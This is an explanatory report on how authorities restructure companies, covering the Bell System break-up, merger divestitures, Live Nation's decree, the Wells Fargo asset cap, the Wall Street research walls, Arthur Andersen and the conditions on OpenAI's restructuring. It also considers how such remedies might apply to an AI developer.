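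AT&T's group of companies, the Bell System, provided most US telephone service. Its local operating companies bought all their equipment from a sister company, Western Electric, which had more than 90% of the equipment market. The Bell System's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies.

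The Defense Department considered Bell vital to national defence and lobbied against a break-up. The 1956 consent order instead required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

The order opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. These citations rose by 17% in the first five years, or about 1,000 in total, relative to citations of similar patents that Bell did not own. The rise was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6% among large, established companies, which had probably found it easier to negotiate licences before the order.

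The study found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was meant to open up. A competitor could now copy Bell's designs, but Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. In other industries Bell did not control the customers, so a company that made transistors could sell them freely. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping to start the commercial semiconductor industry. The published version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) describes the gain outside telecommunications as lasting.

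Citations are an imperfect measure, because an inventor may cite a patent more readily once its owner can no longer demand a fee. But that would not easily explain why citations did not rise in telecommunications.

### The break-up of 1984

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, alleging that AT&T used its local networks to shut out competing long-distance carriers and equipment makers. AT&T settled in January 1982, during the trial. Two years later its local operating companies became seven independent regional companies, known as the Baby Bells. AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The Baby Bells had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment.

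The former Bell companies soon bought more of their equipment from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, according to research cited in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022).

Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the effect on innovation by comparing two sets of technologies. The first set contained narrow fields in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974. The second contained neighbouring fields, within the same broader technology class, in which it had not. The effect is the difference between two changes:

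effect = (change in patents in Bell's fields) − (change in patents in neighbouring fields).

Patenting in Bell's fields and the neighbouring fields followed similar paths until 1982 and then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, Bell's fields gained an average of 14.2 more patents a year per technology class than the neighbouring fields. Across the 75 classes, that comes to 1,065 extra patents a year, a rise of 19% (margin of error 7% to 31%). Industry spending on research also rose after the break-up, which makes it less likely that companies were merely patenting more of what they already did.

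The comparison accounts well for changes that affected all technologies, such as stronger patent protection in the 1980s, but less well for changes specific to telecommunications, such as the spread of digital equipment. It would also overstate the net gain if the break-up drew engineers away from neighbouring fields.

Many people had feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs. To estimate how Bell would have patented if it had stayed whole, Watzinger and Schnitzer built a "synthetic" Bell from IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%), whose combined patenting had matched Bell's before 1982. Bell's real successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this synthetic company, a shortfall equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. But they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations. IBM is an imperfect match because the government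 dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. IBM may have patented more as a result, which would make Bell's decline look worse than it was.

By these estimates, the order reduced Bell's own research output, but other companies more than made up for the loss. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise, of about 15%, in oil technologies after the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil.

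### Where the line ran, and twelve years of supervision

The settlement could divide Bell because much of the company already consisted of separate local operating companies, each with its own wires, exchanges, staff, customers and state regulators. Telephone exchanges in Chicago and Atlanta could have different owners as long as they could pass calls to each other. The settlement left Bell Labs mostly intact within AT&T, though some of its staff moved to Bellcore, a research company that the Baby Bells shared.

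The break-up still needed a great deal of supervision. Judge Harold Greene demanded changes to the settlement before he approved it, and then had to approve AT&T's plan for dividing its assets. The Baby Bells had to upgrade their exchanges so that customers could choose a long-distance carrier and reach it without dialling extra digits. The decree also barred them from offering long-distance and information services, and Greene had to rule on their repeated requests for exemptions. In 1991, after an appeals court told him to reconsider, he reluctantly lifted the ban on information services. Congress replaced the decree with legislation in 1996, twelve years after the break-up.

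The new structure did not last either. By the end of 2006, mergers had reduced the seven regional companies to three, and one of them had bought AT&T and taken its name.

The economist Robert Crandall argues that the break-up was unnecessary, because a rule requiring equal access would have been enough to bring competition to long-distance calls. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that the Federal Communications Commission, the industry's regulator, had spent decades trying to encourage competition through conduct rules. The regulator may have chosen the wrong rules or enforced them badly. But the break-up made the equal-access rule easier to enforce. While AT&T owned the local networks, it lost money whenever a customer switched to a rival carrier. A Baby Bell had no long-distance business to protect, so it had much less reason to obstruct the switch.

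### The sceptical record

Crandall's view of the Bell case comes from a wider review of break-ups, *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001). He searched more than a century of cases under the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, and found only four or five in which a court had restructured a single company that had not gained its position through mergers or conspiracy. He found little evidence that the break-ups had increased competition and output or lowered prices, with AT&T as the main exception. Crandall (2003), in *Costly Exercises in Futility*, extended the argument to break-ups in oil, tobacco, shoe machinery, films and television.

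Crandall disclosed that he had been a consultant to Microsoft while it was fighting its own break-up. His test is sensible, since consumers care about prices and choice rather than the number of companies. But four or five cases cannot establish much, and in an old case it is hard to work out what prices would have been without the order. If a study finds no visible benefit, the remedy may have failed or come too late, or the data may be too poor to show one.

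In a companion study, *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, Crandall and another economist, Kenneth Elzinga, reviewed a sample of conduct orders against monopolists. They argued that any remedy should ultimately be judged by its effect on consumer welfare, and again found little sign of improvement. Together, the two reviews suggest that courts have struggled to repair monopolised markets by any method, and they give no reason to prefer conduct orders to break-ups.

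Elzinga had used a different test in 1969, in an article on whether the government's victories against mergers were "Pyrrhic". He examined 39 cases in which the authorities had challenged a completed merger, and asked whether the remedy had promptly restored the acquired company as a viable, independent competitor. In most cases it had not. Some companies sold only part of what they had bought, and some sales came years after the merger, when little of the original business was left. An order could pass Elzinga's test and fail Crandall's if the restored company survived but prices stayed the same.

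Elzinga's findings help explain why US law changed. Since 1976, companies have had to notify the authorities of large mergers in advance, so most remedies now take effect before or soon after the businesses combine.

### Whole businesses and selected assets

In 2017 the FTC reported on the 89 merger orders it had issued from 2006 to 2012. Its staff examined 50 of them in depth, interviewing buyers, competitors and customers and collecting sales figures. They counted an order as a success if competition stayed at its earlier level or returned to it within two or three years, and as a qualified success if recovery took longer. More than 80% of the 50 orders were successes or qualified successes.

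Success depended heavily on what the companies sold. Where the merging companies were direct competitors and had not yet combined, every sale of an entire ongoing business succeeded. About 70% of sales of selected assets, such as a factory or product rights, succeeded. A buyer of selected assets may have to find its own suppliers, managers or computer systems, and sometimes depends on the seller for them in the meantime.

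There are reasons to discount these figures. The FTC was evaluating its own work, a buyer can survive without keeping prices down, and the agency did not choose at random between divesting whole businesses and selected assets. But the difference in results between the two agrees with common sense and with Elzinga's older cases, and the agency had no obvious reason to invent it.

John Kwoka, an economist who has long favoured tougher merger enforcement, judged remedies by prices instead. His 2015 book, *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, collected published studies of how prices changed after some 40 mergers. Prices rose on average even where authorities had imposed a remedy, and they rose considerably more after conduct remedies than after divestitures.

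Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, published a long critique arguing that Kwoka's sample had too few mergers, that these came from a handful of industries, and that many were decades old. They also said he should have given more weight to precise estimates than to rough ones. Kwoka replied that he had used every study that met his published criteria, and that the changes his critics wanted would not overturn his main findings.

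The critics are right about Kwoka's sample, particularly for comparing remedies, because it included only a few mergers of each type. If one merger in a group of ten raised prices by 50% and the other nine had no effect, the group's average increase would be 5%. The authorities also tend to use conduct remedies and divestitures for different kinds of mergers, so some of the gap may reflect the mergers rather than the remedies. His results are therefore weak evidence that divestiture works better, but the FTC's report does little to contradict them because it covered few conduct remedies.

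### 146 supermarkets for a chain of 18

In January 2015 the FTC allowed the large supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway to merge if they sold 168 stores. Haggen, a chain with 18 stores in Washington and Oregon, bought 146 of them. It grew roughly ninefold within months and entered California, Nevada and Arizona, where few shoppers knew its name.

Haggen filed for bankruptcy that September. It had accused Albertsons of supplying misleading price data and disrupting the handover, and sued for more than $1 billion. Albertsons denied the accusations, and the companies settled for $5.75 million in early 2016. By then Albertsons had bought back more than 30 of the stores through the bankruptcy, and later that year it bought most of what remained of Haggen. As a result of the remedy, stores closed, employees lost their jobs, and many of the assets went back to Albertsons, the company that was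 supposed to face new competition.

The stores were easy to separate because each had its own building, staff and local customers. But a supermarket chain also needs warehouses, suppliers, pricing software and a brand, and Haggen had to expand all of these at once. The FTC had accepted a buyer that had never run a chain that large. The order came too late to be counted in the agency's 2017 report.

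Haggen's collapse seems to have made authorities more cautious. In 2024 Kroger tried to buy Albertsons and offered to sell 579 stores to a wholesaler, C&S. The FTC cited the collapse in opposing the deal, and a federal judge in Oregon blocked it that December after finding the proposed sale inadequate.

### Live Nation's promise not to retaliate

The Justice Department relied mainly on a conduct remedy when it allowed Live Nation, the largest US concert promoter, to merge with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller, in 2010. A promoter decides which venues an artist plays, so the merged company could withhold concerts from a venue that used another ticketing service. The settlement banned such retaliation for ten years. To create competitors, it also required Ticketmaster to sell a ticketing company called Paciolan and license a copy of its own software to AEG, the second-largest promoter,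 according to the Justice Department.

IQ Magazine's *Live Nation-Ticketmaster consent decree extended* reports that AEG never took up the licence and instead launched a ticketing service with a different partner.

The ban on retaliation did not work well either, according to the Justice Department's *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020). The department alleged repeated violations from 2012 to March 2019. In 2017, for example, a Live Nation promoter attended a venue's meeting about ticketing and threatened to withhold concerts. The venue chose a competitor and got no Live Nation shows the following year, though Live Nation had expected to put on three or four a year there. At another venue, Live Nation stopped discussing concerts when the venue chose a competing ticket seller, then got "geared back up" when it returned to Ticketmaster.

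Live Nation denied the allegations and agreed to new terms, so no court decided whether it had violated the order. The new terms extended the order by five and a half years, to the end of 2025, added an independent monitor, made violations easier to prove and set an automatic penalty of $1 million for each violation. In the Justice Department's *Court Enters Judgment That Significantly Modifies and Extends Consent Decree* (2020), the head of the department's antitrust division said that Live Nation had broken its promises to the court and the public.

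This kind of rule is hard to enforce because a company with a reputation for retaliation does not need to make threats. Suppose a competitor's offer is worth $500,000 more to a venue than Ticketmaster's, and the venue expects to earn $900,000 from Live Nation's concerts over the same period. The venue should stay with Ticketmaster if it thinks the chance of losing those concerts is above about 56% (500,000 / 900,000). A monitor can search emails for threats, but a promoter can usually give an innocent reason for sending a tour to a different arena.

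The Justice Department and a group of states sued Live Nation in May 2024, while the extended order was still in force, and asked for a break-up. The trial began in March 2026. Within days the department agreed to a settlement that let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. Most of the states refused to join the settlement and continued the case without the department. KUNC's *Jury finds that Live Nation acted as a monopoly* (2026) reported that the jury found for 33 states and the District of Columbia on 15 April, after four days of deliberations.

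The jury found that Live Nation had illegally monopolised ticketing at major concert venues and the market for large amphitheatres, and had forced artists who wanted its amphitheatres to use its promotion services. *Court filing reveals President Trump spoke to Live Nation CEO* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that the jury put the overcharge at $1.72 a ticket for people in 22 states. The law triples such damages, to $5.16 a ticket.

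A filing by the New York Attorney General (2026) sets out the remedies the states want. The table compares them with the federal settlement, as Houghton (2026) describes it in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*.

| | Federal settlement | States' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ticketmaster | Live Nation keeps it | Live Nation sells it and faces limits on returning to ticketing |
| Venues | Sale of 13 | Sale of enough large amphitheatres to end the monopoly |
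| Exclusive ticketing contracts | New ones last no more than four years | Limits or a ban on new ones, and no enforcement of existing ones at major venues |
| Retaliation | Existing ban continues for eight more years | New ban, with a new monitor |
| Money | $280 million for the states' claims | Damages, penalties and disgorgement of profits from ticket fees |

Neither plan had taken effect by late November 2026. Houghton reports that Judge Arun Subramanian was still reviewing whether the federal settlement served the public interest, and was due to rule by the end of the year on Live Nation's requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. If the verdict stands, he could hear the case for a break-up as early as February 2027. Appeals would probably delay any sale into 2028.

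The Justice Department says its settlement would help artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. That is a fair point, since appeals take a long time. But the settlement relies partly on extending a ban that the department accused Live Nation of violating for seven years. The way the department reached the settlement has also drawn criticism. Neumeister reports that President Trump discussed the lawsuit with Live Nation's chief executive in February, although the company says they did not discuss substantive terms.

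The states have a stronger case for breaking up Live Nation than the government had for breaking up Microsoft or Google. Ticketmaster was a separate company until 2010, so the business has an obvious place to divide, and a milder order has already been tried for fifteen years. Live Nation says the verdict cannot support a sale of Ticketmaster, according to *States Seek Live Nation Breakup after Antitrust Win* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The states still have to show that Ticketmaster could stand alone after so long inside Live Nation, and have asked for the company's internal records on the subject.

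### Could a court divide an AI developer?

A frontier developer might have a single flagship model, a large leased computing cluster, 300 researchers, and a dozen products that all run on the model. A court that wanted to divide such a developer would find no regional networks to separate.

Each successor could have a complete copy of the model's weights. But AEG got a copy of Ticketmaster's software and did not become a second Ticketmaster, whose strength also came from its contracts with venues and its connection to Live Nation's concerts. A company with a copied model would need researchers and computing power to build the next one, or its copy would soon be out of date. The 1956 patent order suggests that compulsory licensing of a model would mainly help companies in fields where the developer controls neither the customers nor the computing power.

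A court could divide the computing cluster on paper, by assigning half the chips or half the lease to each successor. The successors would then have to train smaller models or take twice as long. By the earlier formula, the computation needed is proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text. If a successor has half the computing power and shrinks both by the same factor, k, then

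k² = 1/2, so k ≈ 0.71.

Each successor could train a model with about 71% as many weights on 71% as much text in the same time. The successors would also repeat many of each other's experiments. Competition might eventually make up for these losses, as it did after the Bell break-up. But the new patents in that case came mainly from companies outside Bell, many of which already had experience in the field. An AI developer's competitors can already sell chatbots without its permission, so breaking up the developer might release much less held-back innovation than breaking up Bell did.

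The research staff would be the hardest part to divide, because a court cannot order people to work for a particular company. It can stop the developer from enforcing contracts that keep employees from leaving, and make the developer pay bonuses to those who move to the new business. But if the twenty people who best understand how to train the model all choose the same successor, the other could end up like Haggen, with valuable assets and too little ability to run them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. Inflection kept its models but stopped competing at the frontier.

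The FTC's results suggest looking for a whole business to divest instead. The hypothetical medical assistant might qualify if it had its own engineers, sales staff and contracts with insurers. But if it ran on the developer's general-purpose model, the buyer would need a licence, updates and perhaps computing power for several years. The seller could delay the updates or give its own products a better version, so the court would need something like the equal-access rule and someone to enforce it. Unlike a Baby Bell, the seller would still have competing products to protect. A company that the developer had recently bought and still ran separately would be a better candidate, because it would already have most of what it needed to survive.

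A closer parallel to Bell would be a cloud computing company that owned an AI laboratory and denied chips to competing laboratories. Separating the two would remove much of the company's reason to discriminate, just as the 1984 break-up removed the local networks' reason to favour AT&T.

But that would solve a competition problem. If the laboratory had skipped safety tests to release a model before its rivals, a sale would help only if the old owner had caused the rush. Losing the cloud company's money might slow the laboratory down or make it more desperate for revenue.

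## Wells Fargo, Wall Street research and Arthur Andersen: limits on size, structure and existence

An authority can restructure a company without making it sell any part of its business. US authorities stopped Wells Fargo from growing, walled off research departments inside investment banks, and prosecuted Arthur Andersen, which did not survive the case.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

For years, branch employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, met the bank's sales quotas by opening millions of accounts customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank paid $185 million to two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles. That was many times the fees it had collected on the accounts, but less than 1% of its annual profit of about $22 billion. The bank had also gained by telling investors how many products each customer held, a figure the fake accounts inflated.

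More scandals followed in car loans and mortgages. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve (2018), which supervises Wells Fargo's parent company, barred the bank from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors. Both measures are structural, since one limits the company's size and the other changes its board.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) measured size over two quarters. If A(t) is the bank's average total assets in quarter t, the rule was

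[A(t) + A(t − 1)] / 2 ≤ $1.95 trillion.

The bank could average $2.00 trillion in assets in one quarter if it had averaged $1.90 trillion in the quarter before. This allowed a brief surge but not steady growth. A bank's assets are mostly loans, securities and cash, and new deposits usually add to them because the bank has to hold or lend the money it receives. Wells Fargo could still enter any line of business if it reduced its assets elsewhere.

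To end the cap, Wells Fargo had to:

- submit plans within 60 days for stronger oversight by the board and better control of risk across the company;
- get the Fed's written acceptance of the plans;
- adopt the plans and carry them out;
- complete an outside review to the Fed's satisfaction, originally by 30 September 2018.

The rest of the order would last longer, until a second outside review had checked whether the improvements worked and would last.

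### Why it took seven years

Tim Sloan, then chief executive, told analysts that the bank might satisfy the Fed by that September. He later moved the forecast to early 2019 and then past the end of that year, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) reported that the Fed rejected the bank's first plan in 2018 and that the bank missed an April 2020 deadline for a new one.

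Wells Fargo had more to repair than its executives realised. In *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, Levitt describes how a manager looking into a customer's complaint found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. The bank had no adequate system to ensure that employees processed such deposits quickly, and it had thousands of other procedures to check. Under Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in October 2019, it hired thousands of people to oversee risk. Panels scored each repair out of 100 and sent weak ones back. The bank and the Fed also spent months agreeing on what "adopt and implement" meant.

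The cap cost little at first. When the Fed imposed it, more analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them over the following months. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the bank would otherwise have grown by 5% a year, and that it earns 1% a year on its assets. After t years the annual profit it misses is

1% × $1.95 trillion × (1.05^t − 1).

That is about $1 billion in the first year and $8 billion in the seventh, for a total of about $30 billion. Unlike a fine, a growth cap costs the company more the longer it takes to reform.

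Bloomberg estimated that the cap had cost Wells Fargo roughly $4 billion in profit in an August 2020 analysis and $36 billion in a February 2025 one, assuming that the bank would otherwise have grown like its competitors. Another estimate, based on Refinitiv (2023) data, was that the cap was holding back $6.5 billion of profit and about $70 billion of market value. All of these figures are uncertain. They may be too high, because a bank recovering from a scandal might have grown more slowly than its rivals even without a cap. But Bloomberg's method also leaves out the billions that Wells Fargo spent on fixing its problems.

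On the February 2025 estimate, the cap cost about 195 times as much as the 2016 settlement and about seven times as much as the accounts scandal. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* puts the cost of the scandal at more than $5 billion, including payments to customers.

### Did the cap change the bank?

The fines alone had not fixed the problem. When the Fed imposed the cap, seventeen months after the 2016 settlement, it noted that Wells Fargo still had not fully corrected weaknesses supervisors had already identified. The cap then kept investors' attention on the problem every quarter.

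Wells Fargo missed forecasts and had a plan rejected in its first twenty months under the cap, and much of the serious repair seems to date from Scharf's arrival. Regulators fined the bank $250 million in September 2021 over its mortgage business, and in December 2022 it agreed to pay $3.7 billion to settle with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, who had dissented from the Facebook settlement, worried that new products and other efforts to raise profits had delayed the clean-up, American Banker reported. The cap limited only the bank's total size, so managers could still pursue growth in profitable areas.

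An earlier restriction worked much faster. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed the Fed's review of its "living will", a plan for winding down the bank in a crisis. The Fed barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up international units, and within months the bank won approval for a new plan, according to Levitt. Writing an acceptable plan is a far smaller task than repairing thousands of procedures, so a growth limit probably matters most when the company already knows what it has to fix.

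The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025), Barr credited the bank's managers, its board and strict supervision. The timing raises the question of whether the bank had improved or regulators had become more lenient. Most of Wells Fargo's twelve enforcement orders from the 2010s ended after President Trump's second term began. But the bank had done much of the work before the election, having sent the Fed the outside review by September 2024. The public cannot settle the question, because the Fed keeps most of the evidence confidential. David Zaring, a professor at the Wharton School, called the Fed's handling of the cap "problematically untransparent".

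Other banks noticed the Fed's cap on Wells Fargo. Citigroup's shares fell 5% in October 2024 after its chief executive gave a vague answer about whether the bank was under a secret cap. *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends* (Muccigrosso, 2025) reports that another regulator imposed a $434 billion cap on TD Bank's US retail business that same month over money laundering. TD's failures continued until 2023, more than five years after the Fed capped Wells Fargo. Fear of a cap therefore did not make every bank careful, though it may have helped elsewhere.

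### Who else paid for the cap

Customers could take their business to other banks, so most of Wells Fargo's missed profit was not a loss to the economy. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor who studied the cap, told Muccigrosso that the cap made Wells Fargo lose deposits equal to 2.2% of all US bank deposits. The bank kept households' deposits and gave up larger corporate ones, many of which went to regional banks.

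The Fed eased Wells Fargo's cap quickly, but not quickly enough for some small businesses that needed an emergency loan that week and had no time to switch banks. When the government launched the loans in April 2020, Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion before reaching the cap. The Fed agreed to stop counting those loans, and Dodd Frank Update reported that the exemption would last as long as the lending programmes did. But the first $349 billion ran out within days, and Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million of it.

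Wells Fargo began growing again once the cap ended, and its assets reached $2.08 trillion by the end of 2025. But lifting the cap could not bring back the customers the bank had lost. From early 2019 to March 2025, its deposits stayed flat at about $1.34 trillion, while JPMorgan Chase's grew by 56% and Bank of America's by 43%, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo*.

### Walls inside the investment banks

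The largest Wall Street firms sold investment banking services to companies and also published research advising investors whether to buy those companies' shares. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, analysts praised companies whose banking business their firms wanted. Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch, for instance, privately disparaged internet shares that his firm was recommending to the public.

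In April 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle with the SEC and other authorities. Two more firms joined in 2004. The settlement left research and banking under the same owner but separated them inside the firm:

- Bankers could not supervise analysts, set their pay or decide which companies they covered.
- Analysts could not help to pitch for banking business.
- Lawyers or compliance staff had to be present for most conversations between the two sides.
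- For five years, each firm had to buy research from independent providers and offer it to customers.

The walls between research and investment banking at Wall Street firms were a mild structural remedy. They changed whom the analysts answered to, but the firms' shareholders still profited when favourable research helped to win a client.

Barber and colleagues (2006) found that "buy" ratings fell from roughly three-quarters of all ratings in mid-2000 to a little over 40% three years later. The settlement cannot explain most of that fall, because share prices had collapsed and new industry rules had taken effect before it. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) better isolated the settlement's effect by comparing banks it covered with banks subject only to the general rules. Analysts' bias towards their own firm's banking clients fell substantially at the banks covered by the settlement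 but persisted at the others. The two groups differed in other ways, including how much bad publicity they had received, but this is some of the best evidence in any of these cases that an order changed behaviour.

Kadan and colleagues (2009) found that recommendations also became less informative to investors overall after the reforms. Favourable recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and unfavourable ones became more common and less informative. Many firms had switched from five ratings to three, which may account for part of the overall decline.

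The effect on coverage is harder to measure. Research earns little money by itself, and banking fees had helped to pay for it. Kelly and Ljungqvist (2012) studied companies that lost coverage when brokers closed their research departments between 2000 and 2008, and found that the companies' share prices fell. Those closures had many causes, so the study does not show how much of the lost coverage was due to the settlement.

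The special terms no longer apply. A judge relaxed some of them in 2010 but kept the rule on supervised conversations. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), several banks asked for release in 2025, arguing that general rules now covered the problem. The SEC agreed on 5 December. A federal court ended the remaining provisions on 16 December, according to a case database at NYU Law (2025). The firms must still follow Rule 2241 of FINRA, the industry's own regulator. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) describes the rule as more "principles-based".

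FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defended the decision in *Time to Move On*. He reasonably argues that twelve firms should not have to follow special rules forever because of what they did in the 1990s. But the study by Corwin and colleagues is a reason to worry, because it found that general rules reduced bias at large banks much less than the settlement did. Rule 2241, which dates from 2015, may work better than the rules they studied. Researchers could now check whether bias returns at the firms that have left the settlement.

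An authority could order a similar wall inside an AI developer, so that the sales team could not set the pay or budget of employees who test models for danger. Outsiders can compare analysts' published recommendations with later share prices, but most safety testing happens in private, so they would find it harder to judge whether the developer's wall worked.

### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the Big Five accounting firms, which audited most large US companies. Its client Enron, an energy company that had hidden enormous debts, collapsed in December 2001. Andersen employees had destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) recounts that prosecutors charged the firm with one count of obstructing justice after talks over a guilty plea broke down. Paul Volcker, a former Federal Reserve chairman, offered to lead a new governing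 board and turn Andersen into an audit-only firm, but his plan depended on prosecutors dropping the charge.

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002. The judge imposed a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, which a firm of that size could easily have survived. But SEC rules suspend anyone convicted of a felony from practising before the agency, and Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August.

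In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. It held that the jury instructions had allowed a guilty verdict without proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen had about 200 employees, compared with 28,000 in the United States before the case.

Most of those 28,000 had never worked on Enron. Andersen announced 7,000 job cuts in April 2002, before the trial began. Many of its auditors moved to the four remaining large firms, sometimes as whole offices and with their clients. More than 2,000 public companies had to find a new auditor. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Big Four audited 78% of US public companies, which accounted for 99% of public company sales. It had not yet found evidence that the loss of a competitor had harmed price competition, but a large company unhappy with its auditor now had very few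 alternatives.

The conviction was only one cause of the collapse. Two clients, Merck and Delta Air Lines, had left Andersen before the indictment became public. Andersen also had a poor record, having settled SEC charges in 2001 over its audits of the rubbish company Waste Management. It might have failed anyway under lawsuits from Enron's investors.

Writers disagree about whether the prosecution was right. *Indicting Corporations Revisited* calls it "misguided" and argues that civil penalties against the guilty part of a business hurt far fewer innocent people. *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* concludes that the firm's "death penalty" was justified. Andersen's repeated failures support a severe response. But Volcker's plan would have changed the firm's leadership and business while keeping the firm open, and a court could have undone much of the plan if Andersen had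 won on appeal.

### Do convictions usually kill companies?

Fear of another Andersen had made prosecutors wary of convicting large companies. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2012) tested that fear by examining publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, and found none that had failed because of the conviction. He concludes that the Justice Department should prosecute more companies and save deferred prosecution agreements for extraordinary circumstances.

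His result is good evidence that a conviction doesn't always destroy a company. It is weaker evidence that prosecutors could safely convict any company, because they may have avoided convicting the ones most likely to collapse. Andersen was a partnership, so it falls outside his sample. It was also unusually fragile, because its business depended on trust in its audits and a conviction took away its right to audit public companies. TD's US bank, by contrast, pleaded guilty in 2024 and stayed open.

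An AI developer would probably survive a conviction, as TD did and Andersen did not, because no general rule stops a convicted company from selling software. A developer that depended on government contracts would be at greater risk, since agencies can exclude convicted companies, though they can also grant exceptions. If a developer did collapse, its engineers could join competitors and its creditors could sell its models, so the collapse would punish the owners without necessarily removing a dangerous model from use.

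### A threat that an authority can carry out

The threat of going out of business deters a company only if the company believes it, though Hamdani and Klement (2008) note in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that many people assume the threat gives firms a powerful reason to obey the law. A company worth $10 billion expects to lose $100 million from a 1% chance of destruction, but $500 million from a 50% chance of a growth cap that would cost it $1 billion. Andersen's collapse made the threat of destruction less believable because it left four large auditors, and destroying another would have left only three. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and a deferred prosecution agreement.

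A growth cap is easier to use because a mistake does less damage. If the Fed had misjudged Wells Fargo, it could have lifted the cap the next day, and the bank would have lost only some growth. The bank also had a reason to fix its problems quickly, since it could grow again once it finished. Andersen had little to gain from reform once the criminal charge had driven its clients away. The research settlement fell between the two. The firms could ask a court to relax the separation between research and investment banking, but better behaviour did not automatically loosen it.

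The same flexibility can also cause delay. Keeping the cap in place was almost no burden to the Fed, so it had little reason to hurry, and a company in that position can't easily tell whether it is failing to meet the requirements or just waiting for a decision. To cap an AI developer's growth, an authority would first need a measure of size, perhaps computing power, that was as hard to dispute as a bank's reported assets. It should also publish the conditions for lifting the cap, set deadlines for its own reviews, and decide in advance which emergency uses would not count towards the limit.

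## Who owns and controls the developer: OpenAI, Clearview and TikTok

An authority can also change who owns or governs a company without changing its size. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California put conditions on how OpenAI's nonprofit controls its business. The same year, a federal judge approved a settlement that gave people a stake in Clearview AI, which had collected photos of their faces. In January 2026 TikTok's Chinese owner gave up most of the app's US business under a law that would otherwise have banned it. None of these changes followed a court judgment that the company had broken the law.

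### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's control over it.

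Charity law gave Delaware and California a say in OpenAI's recapitalization plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Either could have gone to court to stop the plan, so OpenAI needed both to agree not to object. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October both states cleared a revised plan with conditions. The nonprofit received a 26% stake in the new company, worth about $130 billion.

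The table sorts the main conditions, most of which come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Condition | What it requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Structural |
| Approvals | The nonprofit must consent to a new mission, a sale of major assets or most new shares that carry votes on directors | Structural |
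| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board can demand safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it | Structural |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board | Structural |
| Independent majority | Most of the company's directors are not employees or managers | Structural |
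| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | Conduct |
| Support | The company gives the nonprofit the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | Conduct |
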